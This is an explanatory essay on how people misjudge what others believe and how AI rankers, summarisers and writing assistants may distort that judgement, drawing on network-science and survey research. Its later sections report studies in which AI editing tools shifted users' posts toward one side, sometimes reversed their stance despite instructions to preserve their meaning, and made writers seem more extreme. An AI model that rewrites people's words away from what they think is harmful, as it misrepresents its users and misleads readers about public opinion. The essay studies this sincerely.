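# How AI intermediaries can distort people's perception of what others believe

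## How people misjudge what others think, and where AI comes in

Whether someone speaks up in a meeting or signs a petition depends partly on how many others they expect to agree. The psychologist Floyd Allport observed in 1924 that people have to infer what others believe from limited and possibly misleading information, as Dale Miller recounts in *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023). Researchers have since found many groups whose members were badly mistaken about one another's beliefs.

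Ranking software now orders much of what people read online, and AI models increasingly rewrite or condense it. An *AI intermediary* is an AI system that chooses, rewords, summarises or reports what other people have said before a user sees it. Researchers disagree about whether such systems make people better or worse at judging what others think. The question also matters for AI development, because developers train models on human judgements of which answers are good and which conduct is acceptable. If the people giving those judgements are wrong about what others think, their error may pass into the models.

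### Own views, estimates and the gap between them

Suppose a street has 100 households and 70 of them want speed bumps. Whether a resident wants the bumps is that person's *own view*, or first-order belief. The resident's guess at how many households want them is an *estimate of others*, or second-order belief. The *perception gap* is the average estimate minus the true share. If the guesses average 39, the gap is 39 − 70, or −31 percentage points, so residents underestimate support for the bumps. Measuring a gap therefore requires asking people for both their own view and their estimate of others. As Reed College's *Pluralistic Ignorance* points out, it also requires a sample that represents the group. Otherwise, the share treated as true may be wrong.

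People's own views and their estimates of what others think can change independently. A chatbot might persuade its users that speed bumps are a bad idea without changing what they think their neighbours want. The only way to find out whether those estimates changed is to ask the users, but researchers often do not.

People can misjudge two kinds of norms. A *descriptive norm* is what people in a group commonly do, and an *injunctive norm* is what they approve of. In an office where most of the staff answer email at eleven at night, late replies are the descriptive norm, even if nearly everyone dislikes the habit and would think well of a colleague who stopped.

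*Pluralistic ignorance* is a state in which most members of a group wrongly think that most others disagree with them. In the usual example, a lecturer invites questions and a baffled student keeps quiet for fear of looking stupid. The student sees no other hand go up and concludes that everybody else understood, but half the room may be reasoning the same way. Miller uses the term more broadly, for any systematic misjudgement that members of a group share about their peers, and insists that it applies only to groups, so a single student who misjudges the class is not an example of it.

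The *false consensus effect* is the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's own view, as when a keen cyclist supposes that half the town would cycle if it had the lanes. It can occur together with pluralistic ignorance, though the two seem opposed. Suppose the 70 households that want speed bumps guess, on average, that 45 households want them, while the 30 opponents guess 25. The overall average is 39, as before. Most of the street believes itself outnumbered, which is pluralistic ignorance. But supporters still give higher estimates of support than opponents do, and researchers usually detect false consensus by this correlation between people's own views and their estimates.

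False consensus alone would produce no perception gap. Let the true share be *p*, and let each person's guess be a blend of *p* and their own answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), with weight *k* on their own answer. Supporters then guess (1 − *k*)*p* + *k* and opponents guess (1 − *k*)*p*. The average guess across the whole group is (1 − *k*)*p* + *kp* = *p*, so the errors cancel. For a whole population to be wrong in one direction, something has to push supporters' and opponents' guesses the same way, and a skewed picture of what everyone else is saying is an obvious candidate.

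### Drinking at Princeton

The classic measurements come from studies that Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller ran at Princeton University and published in 1993 as *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus*. Students rated on an 11-point scale how comfortable they were with drinking on campus, and how comfortable they thought the average student was. The first study had 132 participants and the second 242, according to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI models can stand in for the people in published experiments. Prentice and Miller also asked about friends, and they varied the order of the questions so that the order could not explain the result. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) highlights the varied order when adapting the protocol for simulated participants.

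Students described themselves as less comfortable with drinking than both the average student and their own friends. In a representative sample, students cannot on average be less comfortable than the average student. They also overestimated how alike their peers were. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) summarises these findings and cites an earlier survey by Perkins and Berkowitz (1986) that shows how large such errors can be. Almost two thirds of the students in that survey chose a moderate statement as their own position, roughly that getting drunk now and then is fine if it does not interfere with work. Fewer than 20% chose either of the two more permissive statements, yet over 60% chose one of them as the general attitude on campus.

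Prentice and Miller then studied how such a mistake affects the people who make it. For their third study, they telephoned 25 female and 25 male second-year students in September and again in December. Aghbolagh, Ye and colleagues (2022) report in *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* that the men's own comfort with drinking had moved toward the supposed norm, while the women had mostly kept their private views and gone on drinking in line with a norm they did not share. In a fourth study, of 94 students and a ban on beer kegs, students of both sexes who believed their views differed from their peers' showed signs of alienation from those peers and from the university.

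The men's shift is the finding people remember, because it suggests that a norm with little private support can become real once enough people adjust to it. But the evidence comes from two rounds of phone calls with only 25 men. The study didn't assign some of them to hold the mistaken belief and others not to, so a term at university could have made them more comfortable with alcohol for other reasons.

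Schroeder and Prentice ran a better test. They randomly assigned entering Princeton students to one of two kinds of group discussion, which 452 attended. One kind presented the evidence that students misjudge each other's comfort with drinking, and the other dealt with making responsible decisions at parties. Four to six months later, a subsample answered questions about their drinking, and those who had learned about the misjudgement reported drinking significantly less. Drinking was self-reported, and the experiment had no group without a discussion, because university officials objected to offering some students nothing. Still, this is evidence that what students believe about their peers affects how much they drink. The discussion seems to have worked less by lowering the amount of drinking that students thought their peers approved of, which was the expected mechanism, than by weakening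 the pressure to go along with it.

All of this concerns an injunctive norm, what students approve of. Students also misjudge the descriptive norm, how much their peers actually drink. Hobart and William Smith Colleges' *Students overestimate alcohol abuse* reports research on more than 75,000 students at 130 colleges and universities. Actual drinking was in most cases far lower than students believed, and in some cases lower by three drinks or more. One of the researchers attributed the overestimates to the few drinkers whom everybody notices.

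### Climate action in 125 countries

Princeton in the early 1990s was a small and unusual setting. The largest modern case comes from the Global Climate Change Survey, whose results Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk published in 2024. They placed their questions in the 2021/2022 Gallup World Poll, which reached 129,902 people in 125 countries, with about 1,000 respondents in most of them. Interviewers drew random samples of residents aged 15 and over and spoke to them by telephone in high-income countries and face to face in low-income ones, according to *Global survey shows broad majority of global population supports climate action* (2024), the University of Bonn's account of the work.

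Researchers asked people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, and how many of their fellow citizens they thought would. *More people care about climate change than you think* (Our World in Data, 2024) reports that 69% said they would, while the average estimate was 43%. That is a perception gap of −26 points, and the gap was negative in every country. The researchers told Evans (2024), in *Why global support for climate action is ‘systematically underestimated’*, that a majority was willing to pay in 114 countries, yet in 110, most respondents thought that fewer than half of their compatriots would.

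Some of this gap may not be real misjudgement because, as Our World in Data cautions, people can agree in an interview to give up income without having to do it. If respondents overstate their own willingness but judge their neighbours fairly well, the survey will still show a gap. That could explain part of the 26 points, but probably not most of them, because a similar pattern appears when the question leaves less room for boasting. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) found that 66% to 80% of Americans supported various climate policies, while respondents estimated 37% to 43%. False consensus also appears in views on climate policy. In another American study, the Republicans who most underestimated their party's support for climate policies were those who opposed the policies themselves.

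The survey researchers suggested two possible causes to Evans: news coverage has given a small number of sceptics a lot of attention, and people may see slow progress and conclude that nobody cares. Their survey measured the gap but could not test either explanation. They added that correcting the gap matters more than understanding its causes. That is a reasonable position for climate campaigners, but anyone who wants to know what AI contributes has to understand the causes. The Princeton students had no feeds, and the climate interviews took place before chatbots and AI search summaries came into wide use, so large errors can occur without generative AI. The useful comparison is between the estimates people form through an AI intermediary and those they would have formed without it.

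### From belief to estimate

A reader's estimate of what other people think can go wrong at each of several stages. Only some people express their views. A system selects which of those views to show, and the same system or another may reword or summarise them. The reader then infers what people in general think.

The opinions people hold change over time. Gallup found that 49% of adults in high-income countries called climate change a very serious threat to their country in 2025, down five points from 2019, so an estimate that was accurate a few years ago may be wrong today. Many people also have no settled view until an interviewer asks.

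*Expressing.* People who speak up differ from those who don't. Miller cites a 1972 study of Vassar College in which students overestimated how liberal their peers were, apparently because the most liberal students and faculty were also the most vocal. Miller also cites work on prisons in which the most hardline guards and inmates presented themselves as spokesmen for the rest. People who do speak may also misstate what they think. Bystanders at an emergency act calm while they work out what to do, and each takes the others' calm as genuine. Seeing more people corrects a skewed sample, but it doesn't help when they are all hiding the same doubt.

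An editor, a friend or a ranking algorithm *selects* which expressed opinions to pass on. A person's *exposure weight* is how often other people see that person's opinion, relative to everyone else's. If one camp has higher exposure weights than another, its view makes up a larger share of the opinions people see than of the opinions people expressed.

These two distortions multiply. Return to the street where 70 households of 100 want speed bumps, and suppose that a tenth of the supporters post about it (7 households) but three tenths of the opponents do (9 households). Supporters now make up 44% of the posters, so a majority has become a minority before any software touches the matter. If the neighbourhood app then shows each opponent's post twice as often, a reader sees 7 supporting posts for every 18 opposing ones, and apparent support drops to 28%. In general:

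odds of seeing a supporter = true odds × ratio of posting rates × ratio of exposure weights

Here that is (70/30) × (1/3) × (1/2), or about 0.39 to 1. The ratios can also offset each other. If an app instead gave the quieter camp's posts three times the exposure of the other camp's, it would cancel the imbalance in posting and bring apparent support back to 70%, so selection by software is not harmful in itself.

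*Rewording.* A summary of those posts might read "Residents largely oppose the speed bumps." This would be accurate about the posts but false of the street as a whole. Summaries can also add errors of their own by omitting a minority view, changing "a quarter" to "some", or presenting a grudging yes as enthusiasm.

In the final step, inference, a reader forms an estimate from what they have read. Miller observes that a skewed sample misleads only people who don't notice the skew or don't correct for it enough. On the street, a reader would need to know the ratios of both posting rates and exposure weights to correct fully, and ordinary readers can't see either ratio.

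These misjudgments also reinforce themselves. People who believe they are outnumbered tend to keep quiet, which makes the opinions others hear even more lopsided. Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German opinion researcher, called this the spiral of silence. Once members of a silenced majority begin to repeat what they think is the majority view, even an unbiased sample of public statements misrepresents what people believe. Some people, like the men at Princeton, may come to believe what they at first only went along with.

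### Where AI enters

Four kinds of AI intermediary matter here, and they act at different points in the chain. A *feed ranker* orders posts, commonly by the clicks, replies and shares it predicts they will get (engagement-based ranking), and so sets exposure weights. A *summariser* selects from and rewords reviews, comments or search results to condense them into a few sentences. A *writing aid* drafts or edits a person's own words, so it acts earliest, before anyone else has read the opinion. A *chatbot* can replace most of the chain. A user who asks what people think about immigration or tipping gets a paragraph back and may never see an actual person's opinion.

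Many people already encounter at least one of these intermediaries, the AI search summary. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* surveyed 5,153 US adults in August 2025. Some 65% said they at least sometimes came across AI summaries in search results, and 45% said they did so often or extremely often. That 45% included 62% of adults under 30 and 23% of those aged 65 and over. Another 13% of adults were not sure how often they saw the summaries, so self-reports may well understate exposure. Among those who had seen one, 53% had at least some trust in the information, though only 6% trusted it a lot. The questions covered search summaries on any subject, so the figures do not show how often people see summaries of other people's opinions.

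There are roughly three views on how AI intermediaries affect people's estimates of what others believe. One is that they distort these estimates, because ranking for engagement and machine rewriting make the opinions people see less like what people actually think. A second is that people and their networks cause most of the error, since groups misjudged themselves long before algorithms, and a rare opinion can look common merely because well-connected people hold it (the majority illusion). The third is that AI can correct the error, because a system that can read thousands of opinions could report their distribution more faithfully than a loud minority or a circle of friends.

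## The view that AI distorts by choosing whose opinions are seen

A feed can mislead its readers about public opinion without containing any false or altered posts. This happens when some people's posts reach more readers than others' and those people think differently from everyone else. Network scientists first worked out the mathematics of this for friendships. It supplies the best argument for the view that AI distorts, which is that selection alone can make a small minority look like most of the public.

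### Why friends are a skewed sample

People's friends have, on average, more friends than people in general do. The sociologist Scott Feld described this *friendship paradox* in 1991, and *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (Lee and Jo, 2026) reviews the many versions that have appeared since. The paradox arises because a person with 90 friends appears in 90 other people's circles, while a person with 10 friends appears in only 10. Class sizes show the same effect. If a college runs one class of 10 students and one of 90, the average class has 50 students. But if someone asks all 100 students how big their class is, the average answer is 82, because 90 of them are in the large one.

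The derivation takes a few lines. Let *p*(*k*) be the share of people who have *k* friends, *d* the average number of friends and *V* the variance. Pick a friendship at random, then pick one of the two people in it. Someone with *k* friends belongs to *k* friendships, so the chance of landing on such a person is *k* × *p*(*k*)/*d*. People picked this way have, on average,

Σ *k* × *k* × *p*(*k*)/*d* = (average of *k*²)/*d* = *d* + *V*/*d*

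friends. The variance is zero only if everybody has the same number of friends, so in any other network the average friend is more popular than the average person, and the gap widens as popularity becomes more unequal.

*The Friendship Paradox and Systematic Biases in Perceptions and Social Norms* (Jackson, 2017) gives a short proof that the paradox also holds when each person reports the average number of friends their own friends have, and those answers are then averaged. A friendship between people with *x* and *y* friends adds *x*/*y* + *y*/*x* to the total of the answers and 2 to the total number of friends. The first amount exceeds the second by (*x* − *y*)²/*xy*, which is never negative. In Jackson's count of 14 girls from a 1961 study of high-school friendships, the average girl had 2.6 friends, and the average girl's friends had 3.2.

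None of this affects anyone's picture of public opinion until popularity goes together with a view. Give each person a 1 if they hold the opinion and a 0 if they don't. The same calculation then yields:

share among friends = true share + Cov(number of friends, opinion)/average number of friends

The covariance (Cov) is positive when people who hold the opinion have more friends than average. It is zero when popular people are as likely as everyone else to hold the opinion, and friends are then a fair sample on that question, even if some people have far more friends than others.

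### Three people who look like a majority

An opinion can be somewhat overrepresented in what people see without coming close to looking like the majority view. Lerman, Yan and Wu (2016), in *The "Majority Illusion" in Social Networks*, worked out when overrepresentation creates a false majority. They drew a network of 14 people, three of whom are "active", meaning that they have some trait or opinion. When the three are popular members, each of the 11 others finds that at least half of their contacts are active. If three different members have the trait instead, and every friendship stays the same, none of the 11 others finds that half of their contacts are active.

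Venema-Los, Christoff and Grossi (2023) point out in *On the Graph Theory of Majority Illusions* that "at least half" includes ties, so the example is slightly weaker than the name "majority illusion" suggests. Lerman and colleagues require more than half in the rest of their paper. The effect can also arise in a real network. In *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks*, Lerman (2024) uses a well-known map of friendships in a university karate club with 34 members. Giving a trait to eight members can leave 24 of the other 26 with at least half of their friends having it.

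To calculate how many people see a majority, start with someone who has *k* contacts. Let *r*ₖ be the probability that any one of those contacts is active. It carries the subscript because popular and unpopular people may have different sorts of contacts. One finds it by going through every number of contacts *k*′ that the contact might have, multiplying the chance of that number by the share of people with *k*′ contacts who are active, and adding up the results. If contacts are independent of one another, the number of active ones follows the same binomial distribution as heads in a series of coin tosses. So:

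share who see a majority = Σₖ *p*(*k*) × [Σ C(*k*, *n*) × *r*ₖⁿ × (1 − *r*ₖ)ᵏ⁻ⁿ, over all *n* greater than *k*/2]

Here C(*k*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* contacts out of *k*. A person with three contacts sees an active majority when two or three of them are active. If each contact has a 5% chance of being active, this happens 0.7% of the time. If the chance is 60%, it happens 65% of the time. A false majority therefore requires something that raises *r*ₖ far above the true share.

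Lerman and colleagues identify three conditions behind the illusion. The trait has to belong disproportionately to people with many contacts. The illusion is stronger when contacts are more unevenly distributed, with a few people (hubs) having a very large number and many people having almost none. It is also stronger when hubs link mainly to poorly connected people instead of to each other, since each hub then makes up a large share of the contacts of many people.

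They tested this on simulated networks of 10,000 people, 5% of them active. The share of people with *k* contacts followed a power law, proportional to *k* raised to the power −α, so a smaller α meant more very popular people. When α was 2.1, 60% to 80% of people saw that most of their contacts were active.

That result depended on which people were active. Choosing them at random leaves activity almost uncorrelated with number of contacts, so the researchers repeatedly picked one active and one inactive person and swapped their states whenever the inactive one had more contacts. This concentrated activity among the best-connected people, or hubs. The researchers also swapped links between pairs of people to control how much the hubs were connected to one another. The simulation shows what happens if the best-connected people hold a rare opinion, but not how often they do.

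The illusion also depends on many people having few contacts. If the number of contacts follows a power law with an exponent of 2.1 and a minimum of one, about 64% of people have exactly one contact, so their "majority" is a single person. Someone who follows 300 accounts is harder to fool, but the effect does not disappear in denser networks. Lerman and colleagues tested six real networks, again reassigning the trait among members by hand. When 20% of members were active and the correlation between being active and having many links was strong enough, 60% to 70% of members saw a majority of their contacts active in networks of political blogs, Twitter users and Enron employees' emails. The average member of these networks had between 20 and 30 links. The illusion was weaker in the other three networks, where well-connected members tend to link to each other.

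*Majority Illusions in Large Random Networks* (Venema-Los, Christoff and colleagues, 2026) proves that, as a network grows, the probability of majority illusions goes to zero if opinions are distributed at random, but can go to one if opinions depend on how many contacts people have.

The 2023 paper by Venema-Los and colleagues contains a theorem that looks more alarming: on every network, two opinions can be arranged so that, for more than half the members, the majority opinion among their contacts differs from the overall majority, if ties count as different. The proof picks the arrangement with the fewest links between people who agree. Nobody in it can have more agreeing than disagreeing contacts, because switching that person's opinion would reduce the number of such links further. But real people tend to befriend those who agree with them, so their networks are unlikely to look like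 this.

Many people can also be wrong about which side has the majority even when the average of their impressions is correct. Suppose 55% of a town supports a bypass, and three equally large groups of residents see support of 45%, 45% and 75% among their contacts. The average is right, but two thirds of the town sees a majority against. Researchers call deliberately arranging contacts to create this effect *information gerrymandering*. Venema-Los and colleagues describe earlier work, including an experiment with human participants, in which it succeeded even though everyone had the same number of contacts. In their own small example, every member begins with a majority of red contacts. Changing two links gives everyone a tie, and changing two more gives everyone a majority of blue contacts, although nobody's opinion has changed. Software that recommends whom to follow changes links every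 day, so it could in principle have the same effect before any posts are ranked.

### Hashtags that looked more popular than they were

Following someone on a social platform, unlike friendship, need not be mutual. Alipourfard, Nettasinghe and colleagues (2020), in *Friendship paradox biases perceptions in directed networks*, adapted the mathematics to this case and tested it on Twitter. Their first measure is the formula above with followers in place of friends:

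global bias = Cov(number of followers, trait)/average number of followers

This describes the accounts at the other end of a randomly chosen follow link. It doesn't quite describe what a typical user sees, because people who follow thousands of accounts supply many of the links. So the researchers also calculated, for each user, the share of followed accounts with the trait, and averaged over users. Subtracting the true share gives the *local bias*. Rearranged, their result is:

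local bias = global bias + average number of followers × Cov(trait of the followed account, attention of the follower)

Attention here means one divided by the number of accounts the follower follows, and the second covariance is calculated across follow links. An account makes up half of what a follower sees if they follow two accounts, and a five-hundredth if they follow 500. A trait's apparent frequency is therefore most inflated when the people who have it have many followers who follow few other accounts.

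For the test, the researchers started with 100 users who had discussed California's 2012 ballot initiatives, and added accounts that those users followed until they had 5,599. They then collected everything posted between June and November 2014 by these users and the accounts they followed, more than 600,000 people in total. The friendship paradox was large. Counting only links among the 5,599, the average user had 124 followers, while the average followed account had 367.

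Of the 1,153 most popular hashtags, 865 had a positive local bias, so they looked more common than they were. The most striking example was #ferguson, which spread after a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri. About 3.1% of people used it, but on average 12.1% of the accounts a user followed had used it.

The bias also made some hashtags look rarer than they were, including #oscars and #tcot (short for "Top Conservatives on Twitter"), which were both among the 20 most used. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Alipourfard, Nettasinghe and colleagues (2019) compared two hashtags that were each used by about 2% of people. Local bias made #nyc look 2.2 percentage points more popular than it was, and #rt 1.1 points less popular.

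The study uses real posts and follow links, so it avoids the complaint that Lerman and colleagues had to arrange their illusion by hand. But a hashtag marks a topic, and people on both sides of an argument may use it, so the figures don't show that any opinion looked more popular than it was. The core users also came from one political conversation in one state. The researchers add that they could not see all of these users' followers, and that leaving people out of a network can distort measurements of it.

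### From follower counts to ranked feeds

The hashtag calculation treats every followed account as equally visible. It does not include a ranking algorithm, which would make some accounts more visible than others. Alipourfard and colleagues note that unequal attention could enter their analysis as weights, but they do not give a formula for a ranking algorithm. The next step extends their algebra and is not one of their findings.

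Let *w* be a person's exposure weight, and let *x* be 1 if the person holds the view in question and 0 if not. The share of displayed opinions that express the view is the average of *w* × *x* divided by the average of *w*. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so:

perceived share = true share + Cov(exposure weight, opinion)/mean exposure weight

"Perceived" here refers only to what a reader is shown. If 5% of people hold a view and a ranker shows them ten times as often as everyone else, the mean weight is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.45. The average of *w* × *x* is 0.5, and subtracting 1.45 × 0.05 leaves a covariance of 0.4275. Dividing that by 1.45 gives 0.295, which raises the view's apparent support from 5% to 34.5%. If the ranker showed its holders only twice as often, apparent support would be 9.5%. They would need 19 times the exposure of other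 people to look like half the public.

A ranker can concentrate attention on very few accounts without biasing the average opinion users see, provided those accounts are no more likely than others to hold a given view. Engagement-based ranking biases the average if posts on one side of a question attract more clicks and replies, because the ranker then predicts more engagement for those posts and shows them more often.

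The formula also shows why it is hard to assign blame. *RTs != Endorsements* (2024), a paper on fairness in social media exposure, distinguishes the network of who follows whom, the smaller network of people who actually post, and the network that users see in their feeds. Exposure weights combine all three. Suppose the 5% in the example already reach four times as many readers as other people because they have more followers. Even an unranked feed would then put their apparent share at 17.4%. A ranker that was 2.5 times as likely to show their posts to each follower would raise their total advantage to tenfold and their apparent share to 34.5%. The ranker would be responsible for only the second increase, but an audit that compared the feed directly with public opinion would attribute both to it.

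Rankers can also underrepresent minorities. *Bias Reduction in Social Networks through Agent-Based Simulations* (Bartley, Burghardt and Lerman, 2024) compared five ways of filling a feed on a simulated Twitter-like platform with about 173,000 users, based on the same 2014 data. A random 5%, 15% or 50% of users had a given trait, and users liked 20% of the posts they saw from people who matched them on the trait and 5% of the rest. Two neural-network recommenders trained on these likes showed users with the trait less often than their numbers warranted, and concentrated exposure on fewer accounts. A random feed stayed close to the true share, as did one that chose posts to cancel the link between the trait and popularity.

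It is a small simulation of 36 hours, with simple recommenders that no platform uses in that form. Because the simulation assigned the trait at random, popular users were no more likely than others to have it, so the condition that produces the majority illusion was missing. The simulation is therefore poor evidence about the size of the bias on real platforms. But it shows that a learned ranker can introduce an error of its own that can make a group look smaller than it is.

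### When a false impression changes behaviour

A skewed picture of people's opinions can also change those opinions. In Lerman and colleagues' network of 14, suppose that people adopt the trait once at least half of their contacts have it. The trait then spreads to everybody from the three popular members, but not from the other three starting positions.

Jackson gives two reasons why popular people would behave differently from others. First, some activities, such as drinking at parties, become more attractive as more people join in, and this effect is stronger for people with many contacts. Second, people who like the activity seek out more company, so they become popular among those who do it. Both processes make the heaviest participants more visible to others. Jackson cites a study of middle-school students in which each additional friendship was associated with a 5% increase in the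 probability of smoking.

The model gives each person a taste for the activity *t*, a number of contacts *d* and an expectation *m* of how much others do. With *a* for the strength of social influence and *c* for the cost of the activity, the person's best choice is

amount = (*t* + *a* × *d* × *m*)/*c*

Suppose, for illustration, that *c* is 1, the average taste is 1, and *a* times the average number of contacts is 0.5. If people know what the whole population does, then *m* = 1 + 0.5*m*, and everyone correctly expects an average of 2. If they instead judge by their friends, who have 1.43 times as many contacts as average (a ratio Jackson reports from an Indian village), the friends' average solves *m* = 1 + 0.5 × 1.43 × *m*, which gives about 3.5. People respond to that figure, and the population's true average rises to 1 + 0.5 × 3.5, or 2.75. They still overestimate one another, but the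 activity has actually increased by more than a third.

Whether this exaggeration does harm depends on the activity. In Jackson's model, it makes people better off if it leads them to study more, and worse off if it leads to enough delinquency. If well-connected people instead have more reason to hide something, others will underestimate how common it is and hide it too. This is similar to the pluralistic ignorance in the silent classroom.

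A ranker that favoured the most active participants would strengthen the loop by raising *m* further. It is less clear how far this applies to political opinion, because the feedback needs an activity that becomes more rewarding when others join in. Speaking up for an unpopular view is plausibly such an activity, since it is safer when others do it too, but privately believing that a carbon tax is a good idea may not be.

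Jackson supports the argument with an experiment that Kearns and colleagues published in 2009. Groups of 36 people had 60 seconds to agree unanimously on red or blue, and each person could see only the choices of their neighbours in a network. People earned money only if the group agreed, and they earned more if it chose the colour they preferred, for example $1.50 instead of 50 cents. In 27 rounds, the researchers gave the best-connected positions to a minority that preferred one colour. The groups agreed in 24 of those rounds, always on the minority's colour, even when only six of the 36 people preferred it.

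The experiment shows that a well-placed minority can get a group to adopt its preference, but it doesn't show that anyone misjudged what the majority wanted. A participant who knew that 30 people preferred blue would still have had good reason to switch to red once the neighbours had, because a failed round paid nothing.

### Exposure is not yet belief

The weakest part of the case is its claim about perception, because neither Lerman and colleagues nor Alipourfard and colleagues asked anyone what they thought other people believed. The 12.1% for #ferguson is calculated from follow links and posts, and it counts anyone who used the hashtag even once in about six months. Calling it a perception assumes that people notice and remember everything their contacts post, and take those contacts as representative of everyone.

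Readers may well discount what they see, since most people know that celebrities and activists post more than their neighbours do. Suppose a reader in the 5% example gives the feed a weight of 0.3 and an accurate estimate from elsewhere a weight of 0.7. The reader's combined estimate is then 5 + 0.3 × 29.5, or about 14%, instead of 34.5%. That is still nearly three times the true figure, but no longer close to a false majority. If the estimate from elsewhere is also wrong, the feed may make the combined estimate worse or better.

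Instead of discounting, readers may give extra weight to rare opinions. Bartley and colleagues cite experiments by Kardosh and colleagues in which people looked at a grid of faces and then recalled how many belonged to a minority group. Both minority and majority participants overestimated the number, apparently because unusual faces draw more attention. If the same happens with opinions, even a balanced feed could lead a reader to overestimate how common the rarer view is. Researchers cannot tell from network data which tendency is stronger. They would need laboratory tests of the friendship paradox, in which they control what people see and then ask for their estimates.

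The match with known errors is weak evidence at best. Both Lerman and colleagues and Jackson propose that the friendship paradox helps to explain why students overestimate their peers' drinking. If heavier drinkers have more friends, the paradox would produce this error. But students could also overestimate because they remember a few very drunk peers, or because their peers hide their discomfort with drinking. Telling these explanations apart would require asking the same students who their friends are, how much those friends drink and how much they think the average student drinks.

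For AI in particular, this evidence does not show whether the covariance between exposure and opinion is larger in a ranked feed than in an unranked feed from the same accounts. It also does not show whether users' estimates of public opinion change when the ranking changes. Testing this would require experiments on real feeds.

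## The view that AI distorts by rewriting what people said

Suppose a platform showed every post to the same number of readers. Nobody's opinion would count for more than anyone else's, so the exposure bias would vanish. Readers could still misjudge the public if an AI had altered the posts before they saw them. Let opinions run from 0 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly in favour). With equal exposure,

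perceived average = true average + share of people who use the AI × average change to their posts

If 60% of people polish their posts with AI, and this makes those posts sound 0.05 more favourable on average, the public looks 0.03 more favourable than it is. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so the average is distorted only if the edits tend to shift posts the same way across many users. This is plausible when millions of people rely on the same few models.

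LinkedIn offered a tool of this kind for more than two years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, reports that the company withdrew its "enhance your post" feature in July 2026 and replaced it with a proofreader meant to preserve the user's voice. People can still paste their drafts into a chatbot, and many seem to. Pangram, an AI-text detection company, flagged 40% of long LinkedIn posts and 30% of short ones as fully AI-generated. These figures don't measure how far the posts depart from what the people who posted them think.

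### Editing posts on 13 contested topics

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI edits tend to favor one side of an issue. They gave human-written texts to nine models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen). In one task, the models turned a single-sentence argument from the web into a post. In the other, the models improved an existing Twitter post, for instance by making it "more engaging". The texts covered 13 topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy, school uniforms and atheism. The researchers gave the models standing instructions to keep the user's voice and meaning.

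The researchers built five classifiers per topic to score the opinion in each text. Each classifier converts the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then compares this embedding with the average embeddings of human texts labelled "in favour" and "against", and returns a score between 0 and 1. The researchers averaged the five scores, giving more weight to the more accurate classifiers. Together, the classifiers correctly classified about 87% of the human-written Twitter posts and 90% of the arguments.

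The bias of an edit is the score after the edit minus the score before it. Google's Gemma 3 12B, the model the researchers examined most closely, moved Twitter posts towards "in favour" on five of six topics: abortion, feminism, acknowledging climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. It moved posts about atheism towards "against". Most of the other models behaved similarly, although the bias was too small to distinguish from zero for a few combinations of model and topic. The bias was not simply partisan, since posts about both Clinton and Trump became more favourable.

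These results exclude edits that moved a post across the midpoint, on the assumption that few users would publish a post arguing for the other side. But such reversals were common, and more common in one direction than the other. The table gives the percentage of texts on each side that ended up on the other, for Gemma and for GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model tested.

| Topic | Gemma: against → in favour | Gemma: in favour → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour → against |
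|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Climate change | 56.7 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 0.6 |
| Gun control | 31.6 | 0.2 | 20.8 | 0.6 |
| Abortion (Twitter posts) | 16.6 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| Atheism | 1.3 | 19.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Death penalty | 0.3 | 21.8 | 1.6 | 11.2 |

GPT-5.6 Luna reversed far fewer texts on most topics, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the model.

Some of the reversals look like missed sarcasm. One Twitter user pretended to be alarmed that ice was cracking in summer and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral returned an earnest post about thinning Arctic ice with a hashtag calling for climate action. Another user asked whether the country was desperate enough to consider a woman over 60 as president, and Qwen turned this into praise for her experience. Both users would surely have noticed the reversal, but a user is less likely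 to object when a mildly feminist post comes back as a proud declaration. In one example, that kind of change raised the score from 0.70 to 0.97.

The scores measure how closely a text resembles typical texts from one side, which is not quite the same as how strongly its author feels, and the accuracy figures don't capture the difference. One post in the atheism set was by someone worried about ending up as a vicar. The classifiers rated it as mildly against atheism, and as strongly against it after the AI added a request for prayers. A general tendency to write uplifting language could produce part of the pattern, because hopeful posts about faith resemble religious posts and hopeful posts about feminism resemble feminist ones.

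That would also help to explain why the bias of the models' edits was only moderately correlated (*r* = 0.41) with the opinions they expressed when the researchers asked them directly for a statement about each topic. On atheism, the models' statements were favourable, but their edits made posts less so. Asking a chatbot for its opinions is therefore a poor way to predict how it will change the opinions in other people's posts.

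### Writers rarely change the AI's version

Users can reject an AI's edits, so a bias in the model may not reach readers. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied both writers and readers in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They asked 1,501 British adults for their opinions on three political propositions each, as a rating, as bullet points and as a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph based on one of these three versions, which the writers could edit until they felt it reflected their opinion. They changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, usually slightly, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases.

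Another 10,017 adults rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. The researchers left out cases where writers preferred their own version, since those edits would probably never be published. On 100-point scales, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions and 7.8 points more confident when they wrote with AI. The distortion was smaller, but still present, when the AI started from the writer's full paragraph.

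AI assistance made readers' impressions of the writers less accurate, measured against the writers' answers to the same questions about themselves. This counts against the possibility that the AI was helping people state views they had put too timidly, although just over half of those who preferred its version said it reflected their opinion better than their own had.

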